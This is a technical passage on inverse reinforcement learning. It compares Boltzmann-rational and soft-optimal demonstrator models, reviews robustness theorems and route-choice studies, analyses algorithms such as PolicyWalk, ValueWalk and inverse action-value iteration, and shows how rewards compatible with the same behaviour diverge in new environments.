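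The result for the weaker standard is Theorem 56 in the longer 2024 version. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator infers the right optimal policies for every reward exactly when the true demonstrator gives every action positive probability and its most probable actions are always the optimal ones. This is because the reward the observer infers always makes the demonstrator's most probable actions optimal.

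Many demonstrators are not Boltzmann-rational, and an observer who assumes they are can rank policies wrongly. Suppose a demonstrator takes the better of two actions with probability 0.95, however large the difference between them, and splits ties evenly. In the original example, the observer infers an advantage of −2.94 for both "right" at Start and y at R, where the true values are −0.2 and −3. The observer identifies the best actions correctly but misranks other policies. A policy that always goes right and then takes x loses 0.2, while one that goes right with probability 0.3 and then takes y loses 0.51. The observer calculates these losses as 2.94 and 1.32, so it prefers the second policy.

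The theorem excludes soft-optimal demonstrators, which may give suboptimal actions a higher probability than optimal ones, as Skalse and Abate note. One example is the demonstrator that goes left 55.5% of the time when "right" is better.

Theorem 57 covers the stronger standard, a correct ranking of all policies. It shows that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann-rational model that leaves this ranking correct. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. If an error is harmless, the demonstrator must therefore behave like a Boltzmann-rational one acting on a reward changed in these ways. Of these changes, only the multiplication affects behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing β.

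Theorem 59 is the soft counterpart. A soft-optimal model preserves the ranking of all policies only if the true demonstrator is soft-optimal and differs from the model at most in the weight of its entropy bonus. The reasoning carries over because those two changes to the reward also leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged, and multiplying the reward has the same effect on the policy as dividing the weight by the same factor.

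It isn't surprising that both models tolerate only errors in the noise parameter. Suppose a model's policy depends continuously on the reward and doesn't change when the reward is multiplied by a positive number. Shrinking any reward towards zero then leaves the policy unchanged, so by continuity it must equal the policy for zero reward. Every reward would give the same policy, so a continuous model can be informative about rewards only if its policy depends on their scale. Skalse and Abate use this argument to suggest that other models will behave like these two.

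They give no theorem for the soft model under the weaker standard, because they couldn't express the condition as an intuitive property of the demonstrator. But the soft inversion shows that the observer infers the right optimal policies exactly when the policies that maximise the expected discounted sum of log π(a|s) are the truly optimal ones. Boltzmann-rational behaviour does not meet this condition in the original example.

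Skalse and Abate conclude that the soft model is less robust to misspecification than the Boltzmann-rational model but more robust than a model of perfectly optimal behaviour, which tolerates none. The comparison with the Boltzmann-rational model needs care because, by their lemma, each noisy model tolerates exactly the demonstrators we get by changing the reward in a way that preserves the optimal policies and then applying the model. The same changes to the reward leave both models' policies unchanged, so the two sets of tolerated demonstrators match one for one. The Boltzmann-rational model's set is easier to describe and includes many plausible demonstrators, but it isn't larger in any obvious sense.

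Under these theorems, any difference in optimal policies, however slight, counts as a failure. The soft reading of the Boltzmann-rational policy reverses the choice at Start, but its STARC distance from the true reward is only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The much larger mistake at R is a mistake under both rewards. Skalse and Abate introduced the distance-based analysis partly because their earlier one couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

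### Why one policy cannot show which model is right

With one environment and no restriction on the reward, an observer cannot tell which model is right by comparing how well they fit. Each model can exactly fit any policy that gives all actions positive probability, so their best fits have the same likelihood. More data would only make the estimates of those probabilities more precise.

To tell the two models apart, the observer needs some constraint on the reward. If the payoffs were known, as in a laboratory experiment with money, the observer could infer from the choices at R that β = 1. The probability of "left" at Start would then be 0.550 under the Boltzmann-rational model and 0.628 under the soft-optimal one, a difference of two standard errors after about 160 visits to Start. Behaviour in a second environment can also help if the reward stays the same. For example, adding a third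 equally good action at L would raise the soft-optimal probability of "left" to 0.674 and leave the Boltzmann-rational one at 0.550.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows even less and must infer both the reward and the planner, which can be any function from rewards to policies. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Taken literally, the theorem means that we can learn nothing about the reward from the policy alone.

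Normally we would reject a contrived planner and look for a simpler explanation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that simplicity doesn't help, measuring it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A planner that ignores the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, takes little more than a description of the policy. So does a planner that maximises only the next reward, paired with a reward of 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for the rest. A reasonable explanation, with human goals and human biases, is probably more complex than either. Reversing the sign of its reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise also gives another explanation of about the same complexity.

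These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone can't supply. Choosing between the maximum and the log-sum-exp is a mild case of this problem, because both are sensible planners and the damage from choosing wrongly is bounded, but the observer still can't determine the right one from the policy alone.

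### Comparisons on human choices

Studies of drivers' routes can compare the two models because they assume that one reward function, built from road features, applies to trips with many different destinations. Each destination gives a slightly different decision problem, so the models no longer fit equally well.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) reports the first large comparison. The researchers recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network with over 300,000 road segments as states. After cleaning the data, they trained on 20% of the trips and tested on the remaining 7,403. Every model predicted the route from its origin and destination, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. The paper's "action-based" model is the Boltzmann-rational model, with a softmax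 over the value of the best route after each turn.

| Measure | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of route distance matched by the most likely path | 77.30% | 78.79% |
| Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance | 50.37% | 52.98% |
| Average log probability of a driver's path | −7.91 | −6.85 |

The soft-optimal model did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap in log probability means an average path is about 2.9 times as likely under the soft model. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since Ziebart and colleagues fitted the soft model over a limited class of reasonably good paths, while the action-based model spreads its probability over every turn a driver could take. The gap in matched distance was modest by comparison. Choosing the fastest route by expected travel time, without learning from drivers, matched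 72.38% of the distance.

Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one road leads to route 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 divide. The soft-optimal model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The Boltzmann-rational model compares only the best continuation on each side, so route 3 gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order, so this model's probabilities change. Ziebart and colleagues regard the model's behaviour as a defect, because a better route can be less likely than a worse one. If route 3's reward were 0.1 lower than the others', the model would still give it a probability of 0.475, against 0.262 for each of them.

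The soft-optimal model has the opposite defect. Without discounting and with predictable transitions, it always makes the best whole route the most likely one, but the most likely first turn may not be the best first turn. Which defect matters more depends on the roads. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of one small block they go round, most drivers probably regard them as a single route, so one half is the better prediction for the probability of route 3. This is the red bus and blue bus problem with the choice spread over two junctions.

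*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a far larger comparison, covering 360,000 validation trips in nine metropolitan areas. Each model learned a reward for every road and was tested on whether the best route under that reward exactly matched the driver's route. Finding the best route is ordinary planning with an inferred reward, and at this step the wrong reading of the driver's behaviour can reverse a choice.

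| Reward function | Driving, Boltzmann-rational | Driving, soft-optimal | Two-wheelers, Boltzmann-rational | Two-wheelers, soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in road features | 45.24% | 45.21% | 49.33% | 49.14% |
| Separate value for each road | 49.00% | 49.22% | 53.75% | 54.01% |
| Neural network | 46.17% | 45.44% | 49.73% | 49.61% |
| Neural network plus separate values | 49.88% | 50.07% | 55.46% | 54.90% |

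The Boltzmann-rational model is ahead in five of the eight comparisons, and in the same five it assigns a higher likelihood to the drivers' choices. Most of the differences are too small to mean much, since only three exceed two standard errors, or about 0.24 percentage points with 360,000 trips. Two of those three favour the Boltzmann-rational model, and the third, at 0.26 points, favours the soft-optimal one. The choice of reward function matters far more than the choice of demonstrator model.

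A numerical problem may also have hurt the soft-optimal model in this setting. Trips have no discounting, so when rewards are close to zero, the number of long routes can grow faster than their probabilities shrink, making the soft values infinite. This caused sudden jumps in the Google team's training loss, which they managed by choosing starting points and learning rates carefully. A hard maximum over routes with negative rewards doesn't have this problem.

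They also built a model between the two that uses the log-sum-exp for the first H steps and the ordinary best route after that. H = 1 gives the Boltzmann-rational model and an unlimited H gives the soft-optimal one. In terms of D, the driver values the options at the next H − 1 choices and ignores those at later choices. With H = 10, the model gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the soft-optimal model. The team suggests that people may consider many routes over a short distance and approximate beyond it.

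The evidence for this is weak. The intermediate model's best results were 50.30% for driving and 55.64% for two-wheelers, which beat the better of the two pure models by 0.23 and 0.18 points, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably following the suggested route, and for those trips the comparison reflects the navigation software more than how drivers choose.

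## Algorithms that fit or invert the model

Algorithms that use the Boltzmann-rational model differ in how they choose among the compatible rewards. Bayesian methods use a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the observer fixes before seeing any data. Inverse action-value iteration solves linear equations that leave one number undetermined in each state, and the numerical solver sets that number.

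### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm takes the transition probabilities, γ, β, a prior over reward functions and a list of observed state-action pairs. It returns many reward functions sampled from the posterior.

PolicyWalk starts from a random point on a grid of reward functions and uses policy iteration, a standard planning method, to find the optimal policy for that reward. At each step, it picks a neighbouring reward at random and computes the value of every action under the new reward and the old policy, which requires only solving linear equations. If no action has a higher value than the policy's choice, the policy is still optimal and these values are Q*. Otherwise, policy iteration resumes from the old policy and usually needs only a few rounds.

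The algorithm then scores the new reward by multiplying its prior probability by the model's probabilities for the observed actions. If the new reward scores higher than the current one, the algorithm always moves to it. If it scores lower, the algorithm moves to it with probability equal to the new score divided by the current one, and otherwise keeps the current reward. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir report the mean of the visited rewards and prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimises the expected loss of return.

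They tested PolicyWalk on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, using a uniform prior. It came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less return. To avoid overfitting, they let rewards depend only on the state, which is partly why distance from the true reward is meaningful here. In a random process without terminal states, this restriction normally leaves only an additive constant undetermined. But state-only rewards cannot explain many demonstrators' choices, such as those at R in the two-branch example.

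### What the prior decides

The likelihood is a product of action probabilities, and compatible rewards give the same probabilities. When PolicyWalk compares two compatible rewards, their likelihoods cancel and only the ratio of their priors remains, no matter how many observations there are.

The table applies three priors to the five compatible rewards listed earlier for the two-branch example. Each prior treats the six expected rewards as independent. The entries give each reward's posterior density relative to that of the true reward.

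| V at Start, L, R | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Laplace, proportional to exp(−\|r\|) | Uniform from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 5.7 | 44.7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1.6 (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1.6 | 17.7 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1.7, 0, 3 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 10, −4, 6 | below 10⁻⁵⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |

The Gaussian prior favours the third row because its rewards have the smallest sum of squares. The Laplace prior favours the zero-value reward because it has the smallest sum of absolute values. Both choices come from the priors, not from anything about the demonstrator.

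If the observer's priors on the rewards are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the posterior along the shaping directions equals the prior, because the likelihood doesn't change along them. In the other directions, the data eventually determine the reward. The posterior mean therefore approaches the shortest compatible reward, which in the example is 0.422 for "left", −0.422 for "right", 0.106 for both actions at L, and 1.394 and −1.606 at R.

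Ramachandran and Amir suggested Gaussian or Laplace priors on rewards when most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior when a few goal states have high rewards. For an adventure game, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because the reward for picking up the treasure shouldn't depend on whether a door is locked.

To infer rewards that depend on history, Topper and colleagues assumed a known, finite list of possible reward values and gave each transition a 75% prior probability of having zero reward. During the search, they reduced the influence of the data but not the prior, so that a high β would not make the data overwhelm the prior. In a gridworld where a robot fetches coffee, an agent trained on the inferred reward earned 0.68 on average, compared with 0.55 for the noisy demonstrator.

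All this assumes that the likelihood includes the softmax denominator, which Ramachandran and Amir treated as a constant. Their proof that PolicyWalk converges quickly uses the sum of β Q* over the observed pairs, which can differ between compatible rewards. After one observation of "left" at Start, this sum would make the last row of the table e⁹ times as likely as the true reward, because V at Start is 10 in that row and 1 under the true reward. Worse, in a process without terminal states, the sum is largest when every state has the maximum reward, whatever the demonstrator did. An implementation therefore needs the full denominator.

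The convergence proof also requires a bound on rewards that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir consider this harmless because the observer can rescale the rewards afterwards, but with β fixed, such small rewards make behaviour nearly random. With 1,000 states, rewards no larger than 0.001, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, no action could be more than about 0.2% likelier than another. The bound also keeps the scores of any two rewards within a fixed factor of each other, so the guarantee covers only cases where the data barely change the prior.

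PolicyWalk's practical weakness is that it must solve for Q* repeatedly. Brown and Niekum estimated that one posterior sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of reinforcement learning. They avoided this by changing the model to use rankings of whole demonstrations, whose returns are easy to compute for any candidate reward. Their method generated 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop.

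### ValueWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and reversed the order of calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a table of Q*-values and computes the reward from it:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) max_b Q*(s',b).

Once ValueWalk has proposed the Q*-values, every term on the right-hand side is known, so it can compute r in one pass through the table. Going from r to Q* takes more computation because Q* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, and the planner has to iterate until the two sides agree. ValueWalk then scores the proposal with a likelihood and a prior, as PolicyWalk does, computing the first directly from Q* and the second from r. This produces posterior samples of both Q* and r.

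The algorithm moves in the space of Q*-values but the prior is over rewards, so the score needs a correction for how volumes change between the two spaces. For example, with a single state, "stay" as the only action, and γ = 0.5, r is half of Q*, so an interval of Q*-values maps to an interval of rewards half as long. In general, the correction factor is the determinant of I − γP̄, where I is the identity matrix and P̄ gives the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the greedy policy. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out this factor made little difference to the samples. The factor can't affect the choice between compatible rewards, since these have the same greedy policy and so the same determinant.

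The calculation is also easy to differentiate. ValueWalk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the score to make large moves that are still likely to be accepted. To get smooth gradients, ValueWalk replaces the maximum with an average of the Q*-values under a softmax with its own inverse temperature. At R in the two-branch example, an inverse temperature of 1 would give 1.46 instead of 1.6, and the reward computed for "right" would be 0.07 instead of 0. At an inverse temperature of 3, both errors would be under 0.001.

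Bajgar and colleagues compared the speed of three samplers on gridworlds. They included PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to separate the benefit of using gradients from that of working with Q*-values. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, a measure that adjusts for correlation between successive samples.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
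| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. Using gradients accounts for a factor of about 13, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards accounts for a further factor of 24. On the nine-state gridworld, statistical tests found no difference between the two methods' posteriors, as expected, since both use the same prior and likelihood.

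That gridworld also shows the ambiguity. Its goal, in the top right corner, has a reward of 10 and ends the episode. After 50 demonstrated steps and with a Gaussian prior, the posterior still allowed a mildly negative reward there. The demonstrator might head for the corner because it is rewarding, or because ending the episode stops the losses from other squares. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too.

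For problems with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q*. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The baselines were AVRIL, a faster Bayesian method by Chan and van der Schaar, and two methods that imitate the expert without inferring a reward. ValueWalk came close to expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but it took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. In these tests, ValueWalk evaluated the prior only on recorded transitions. It also used the single observed next state instead of averaging over possible next states, so it treated a lucky outcome as certain.

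### Later Bayesian methods

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues followed ValueWalk with QVIRL, a method that fits a Gaussian distribution over Q*-values instead of sampling them. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, and the embeddings determine how the Q*-values are correlated. Shifting all of a state's Q*-values equally doesn't change the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the distribution must allow them to rise and fall together. The Bellman equation then gives a distribution over rewards, but this step needs an approximation because the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian.

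Training minimises the sum of the reward distribution's error in predicting the expert's actions and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Shifting from one compatible reward to another doesn't change the prediction error, so the prior determines which of them are favoured, as in PolicyWalk.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random gridworlds of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. They used ValueWalk as the reference for the true posterior. A 90% credible interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it for 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 70.8 for QVIRL, 75.4 for ValueWalk and −22.2 for AVRIL.

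QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that estimates a single soft Q-function. Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian method to train from raw pixels, although Brown and Niekum had done something similar in 2019 with rankings of demonstrations. In games like these, QVIRL can compare the reward with the prior only at states in its training data.

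An observer can also rely less on the prior by collecting different data. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same demonstrator model and a prior over state-action rewards, but lets the observer request demonstrations in a series of environments, choosing each to gain the most information about the reward. This can distinguish rewards that are all compatible with the demonstrations from one environment. In the two-branch example, if the observer could swap the destinations of "left" and "right", the demonstrator's preference for "left" would change from 0.2 to −0.2. From these two values, the observer could infer that both moves have the same reward and that V*(L) is 0.4 higher than V*(R).

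### Inverse action-value iteration

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, inverted the model directly, without priors. Their algorithm, inverse action-value iteration, sets β to 1 and computes a reward for each state-action pair from the demonstrator's action probabilities, the transition probabilities and γ.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, so that it already has values for the next states when it reaches state s. For each action it computes

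η(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γE[V(s')],

which is the log-probability of the action minus the discounted value of where it leads. The softmax fixes the differences between Q*-values in a state, so the difference between the rewards of any two actions must equal the difference between their η values. Kalweit and colleagues write one equation for each action, comparing it with the average of the others:

r(s,a) − average of r(s,b) over b ≠ a = η(s,a) − average of η(s,b) over b ≠ a.

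After solving these equations for every action in s, the algorithm computes the Q*-values of s from the rewards and moves to an earlier state. If the problem has loops, it repeats the whole pass until the rewards converge.

The printed formula for η averages over next states before taking the maximum over next actions, which is the wrong order when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to R or to a copy of R in which x and y have swapped rewards. The agent can choose the better action after seeing which state it is in, so the next state is worth 1.6. The printed formula gives 0.1, the value of choosing an action before seeing the state. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, correctly take the maximum before averaging.

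### Does it recover the true reward?

Kalweit and colleagues state that they can "recover the true reward function of the MDP in closed-form" when the demonstrations come from a Boltzmann-rational expert, but their equations can't determine the true reward. At R the two equations are r(x) − r(y) = 3 and r(y) − r(x) = −3, which are the same equation. In a state with n actions, the n equations sum to zero on both sides, so at most n − 1 are independent. Adding any constant to all the rewards in a state gives another solution, and this constant is the free value V(s) from the formula for compatible rewards.

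The paper's appendix proves that the system has rank n − 1 to show that a solution always exists, then states that a solver "such as least-squares" can find one. Least squares doesn't determine which solution to choose, because every exact solution has zero error. Common routines, such as NumPy's, return the solution with the smallest norm in this situation, but the paper doesn't mention this rule. Zhu and colleagues also specify only least squares.

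If the solver uses the minimum-norm rule, the rewards in every state average zero. In the example, this gives (0, 0) at L and (1.5, −1.5) at R. R then has value 1.5 and L has value 0, so "left" needs a reward 0.95 higher than "right" to produce the observed preference of 0.2. The rewards at Start are therefore (0.475, −0.475). A demonstrator with these rewards would behave exactly like the original one, but the original gets 0 for either move at Start and 2 for either action at L.

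Kalweit and colleagues offer inverse Q-learning for problems without a transition model. It updates a table after each observed step, changing only the reward of the action the expert took, so most of the adjustment goes to frequent actions. If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is small, the rewards at R end up near 2.86 and −0.14. The two versions of the method recover different rewards from the same behaviour.

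| Rule for choosing | left | right | x at L | y at L | x at R | y at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Mean under a Gaussian prior | 0.422 | −0.422 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 1.394 | −1.606 |
| Minimum norm in each state | 0.475 | −0.475 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Step-by-step updates from zero | 0.896 | −0.733 | 0 | 0 | 2.858 | −0.142 |
| Last action in each state pays zero | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

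The Gaussian row differs from the minimum-norm row because the prior minimises the norm of the whole reward at once, while the solver treats each state separately.

The minimum-norm reward is the advantage of each action relative to the uniformly random policy. It is the only compatible reward that averages zero in every state, and so gives a uniformly random agent a value of zero everywhere. As a check, a random agent would earn 0.1 on average at R under the true rewards, so x is 1.5 better than average and y is 1.5 worse. The algorithm therefore recovers the true reward if and only if the true rewards average zero in every state.

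This also helps with a doubt about convergence. In NeurIPS's 2020 reviews of *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, one reviewer asked whether the repeated passes must settle down when a problem has loops, and still wanted a formal guarantee after the response. Under the minimum-norm rule, substituting the rewards into the Bellman equation leaves

V(s) = max_a log π(a|s) − mean_a log π(a|s) + γ × mean_a E[V(s')],

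where the means give every action equal weight. This is the ordinary equation for the value of a random policy, so for γ < 1 the passes converge to its one solution.

Another reviewer understood the method to assume known rewards at the end of the episode, which would help but would not be enough. If the observer knew the rewards at L and R, the equations at Start would show that "left" and "right" have equal rewards, but those rewards could both be 0 or both be 5. The observer needs to know one reward in each state, or an equivalent condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a method for soft-optimal demonstrators, states such a condition explicitly. The observer specifies a reference policy and a function of the state, and the method returns the one reward whose average under that policy equals the function in every state. The minimum-norm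 rule amounts to a uniform reference policy and a function that is zero everywhere.

### Tests of the inverse methods

Kalweit and colleagues evaluated their algorithms on Objectworld, a grid of 1,024 squares with 50 coloured objects, where rewards depend on the distance to certain colours and 30% of moves go in a random direction. The demonstrations contained 1.7 million transitions that matched the expert's softmax probabilities. For each method, they measured how much value the recovered policy lost under the true reward. The table also covers a greedy expert that always takes the best action.

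| | Inverse action-value iteration | Inverse Q-learning | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy, one planning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax expert: loss | 0.09 | 1.47 | 11.58 | 4.33 |
| Softmax expert: time | 1.8 minutes | 21 minutes | 8.1 hours | 12.2 hours |
| Greedy expert: loss | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Greedy expert: time | 0.04 hours | 0.7 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.9 hours |

The new algorithms are faster because maximum-entropy methods must solve the planning problem again after every change to the reward. The losses are harder to compare because the softmax expert follows the model that the new algorithms assume, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out. The maximum-entropy baseline can also represent only linear rewards, while Objectworld's are non-linear. A neural-network version of the baseline did better than the new methods with few demonstrations and fell behind only beyond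 256 trajectories.

These losses don't test the claim about the true reward, because they depend only on the recovered policy and every compatible reward would score the same. The minimum-norm rule removes the part of the reward that all actions share, so if a square in Objectworld gives the same reward for every action, the rule can't recover that reward unless it is zero.

For the greedy expert, the algorithm adds a small number ε to the probabilities of actions the expert never takes. The recovered policy can still be good, but the sizes of the rewards depend on ε and reveal little about the expert's preferences.

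The deep version, for continuous states, replaces each table with a neural network. One network learns to predict the expert's action, which supplies the log-probabilities. The other three learn the discounted value of the next state, the reward and Q*. Each network trains towards targets computed from the others, using slowly updated copies to keep the targets stable. Kalweit and colleagues add a further Q-function that maximises only over permitted actions, so an imitator can obey rules the expert ignored.

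Kalweit and colleagues tested this constrained version on lane changes in a traffic simulator. The expert had learned to drive without a keep-right rule, but the imitator had to follow one. After training on 50,000 recorded samples, the imitator drove nearly as fast as the expert and never broke a constraint in the test scenarios. Even 1,000 samples, about half an hour of driving, gave good results. An agent trained with the same rule on the true reward, and with the same number of samples, did much worse. They suggest that their inferred reward speeds up learning because it contains long-term information. This would make sense for a reward close to an advantage function, which already reflects the later consequences of each action.

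Zhu and colleagues applied inverse action-value iteration to animal behaviour, assuming that an animal switches between a few intentions, each with its own reward function. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step and running the method for each intention. On recordings of mice in a maze with 127 locations, it predicted held-out behaviour better than a maximum-entropy method whose rewards vary smoothly over time.

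Zhu and colleagues' method also did better in a simulated gridworld when both models had only one intention, which they attribute to the closed-form solution. A likelier reason is that inverse action-value iteration gives each action its own reward and can match any set of probabilities, while the rival method builds its rewards from maps over locations. The hard maximum can't explain the difference, because in a single environment either demonstrator model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The flexibility of separate rewards for each action makes the results harder to interpret. Whether a location looks rewarding for a thirsty mouse depends partly on a constant set by the least-squares solver, and the mouse's behaviour can't confirm or contradict that constant.

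## What the remaining ambiguity affects

The algorithms in the last section each pick a reward, or a distribution over rewards, from a set that the demonstrator's behaviour can't narrow any further. This choice makes no difference in some uses but can reverse the recommended action in others.

### What all compatible rewards agree on

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every policy's expected return from state s by Φ(s), and redistribution doesn't change any policy's return. Two compatible rewards therefore give the same difference in return between any two policies from any given starting state. In the two-branch example, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.8 under the true reward. Under the compatible reward with V equal to 10, −4 and 6 at Start, L and R, they are worth 10 and 9.8, so the difference is still 0.2.

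All compatible rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, which Skalse and Abate state as Corollary 48 of their 2024 paper. An observer who wants a good policy for the environment where the demonstrator acted can use any compatible reward equally well. Skalse and Abate require that the demonstrator follow the assumed model and that the environment not change.

A perfectly optimal demonstrator gives a weaker guarantee, because its behaviour determines which policies are optimal but not how the others rank, except in problems with a single state and two actions. In the example, going right one time in ten and then taking y loses 0.17, slightly less than the 0.2 lost by always going right and then taking x. If the reward for y at R were −100, the optimal policy would be the same, but the first policy would lose about 5.1 and rank below the second.

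Even when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, compatible rewards can make V(Start), the value of being at Start, any number. If a third action were added at Start that ended the episode with no reward, it would be the best action under some compatible rewards and the worst under others.

### New transition probabilities

Successor-state redistribution is harmless only under the transition probabilities of the training environment. Suppose the observer has inferred payoffs of −10 and 14 for x at L instead of the true 3 and 1, and the chance of T1 then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The true value of x is now 2.2, but its value under the inferred payoffs is −0.4, so the observer would choose y, which is worth only 2.

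Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 4.2. Given any reward, any two sets of transition probabilities and a target number for each state and action, the reward can be redistributed so that its expected values stay the same under the first set and equal the targets under the second, wherever the two sets differ. This requires solving two equations for each state and action, one to keep the old average and one to reach the new target. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. For x at L, a payoff of u in T1 and 4 − u in T2 gives a value of 2 + 0.2(u − 2) when the chance of T1 is 0.6, so choosing u can produce any value.

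Environments often change because an observer learns a reward in a simulator and uses it in the real world, where the dynamics differ slightly. By Theorem 52 of Skalse and Abate, even a slight difference in a single state removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. By Theorem 53, the set of compatible rewards then has a STARC diameter of 1, the largest possible. This holds for every true reward, so knowing that some are unlikely doesn't help on its own.

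The theorems allow rewards of any size, and small changes in the environment do damage only when rewards are very large. If the chance of T1 rises only to 0.501, the payoffs must be about −1,198 and 1,202 to bring the value of x down to −0.4. An observer who knew that no reward in the example exceeded 3 in absolute value would conclude that the value of x is within 0.6 of the value of y when the chance of T1 is 0.6, and within 0.006 when it is 0.501. A limit on the size of rewards therefore makes the damage proportional to the change, but the observer cannot learn that limit from the demonstrations.

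Transitions that were impossible in training are a particular hazard because their rewards can be anything. If an algorithm set the reward for reaching R after choosing "left" to a million, and "left" later led to R one time in a hundred, the apparent value of "left" would rise by 10,000.

### A new discount

Reward shaping doesn't change the optimal policy under new transition probabilities, provided the reward can depend on the next state. It can change the optimal policy under a new discount factor, because the terms it adds at successive steps cancel only at the original discount.

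If V = (0, −10, 0) for Start, L and R, and γ = 0.5, the formula for compatible rewards gives 5 for "left" and −0.2 for "right" at Start, −10 for both actions at L, and 0 and −3 at R. With these rewards and γ = 0.9, "left" is worth 5 − 9 = −4 and "right" is worth −0.2, so "right" looks better by 3.8. Under the true reward at γ = 0.9, "left" is better, at 1.8 compared with 1.44 for "right".

For any compatible reward, the apparent lead of "left" over "right" at a new discount γ' is

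0.2 + (γ' − 0.5) × [V(L) − V(R)].

The true difference between V(L) and V(R) is 0.4, but the demonstrations do not determine it. Even at γ' = 0.51, the sign is wrong if V(L) is more than 20 below V(R).

Theorem 54 of Skalse and Abate shows that the same failure is possible in every environment where some action affects the next state, and Theorem 55 shows that the STARC diameter is again 1. Where actions never affect the next state, no agent has to choose between a small reward soon and a large one later, so the discount is irrelevant. Both pairs of theorems also cover soft-optimal and perfectly optimal demonstrators, so changing the demonstrator model doesn't avoid the problem.

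### Rewards that depend on less

Skalse and Abate note that Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action, because this rules out redistribution. They also warn that the inferred reward may still fail in a new environment, because V remains undetermined and the averaged shaping term depends on the old transition probabilities.

The next table shows how much better "left" looks than "right" in four settings, for four compatible rewards of this restricted kind. In the third setting, "left" slips to R 5% of the time. In the fourth, the two actions swap destinations.

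| V(L) − V(R) | Training environment | Discount 0.9 | 5% slip | Destinations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −10 | 0.2 | −3.8 | 0.45 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.2 | −0.05 | −9.8 |

The second row includes the zero-value reward. An agent that optimises this reward chooses the demonstrator's most likely action in each state, even when that action no longer leads to the better state.

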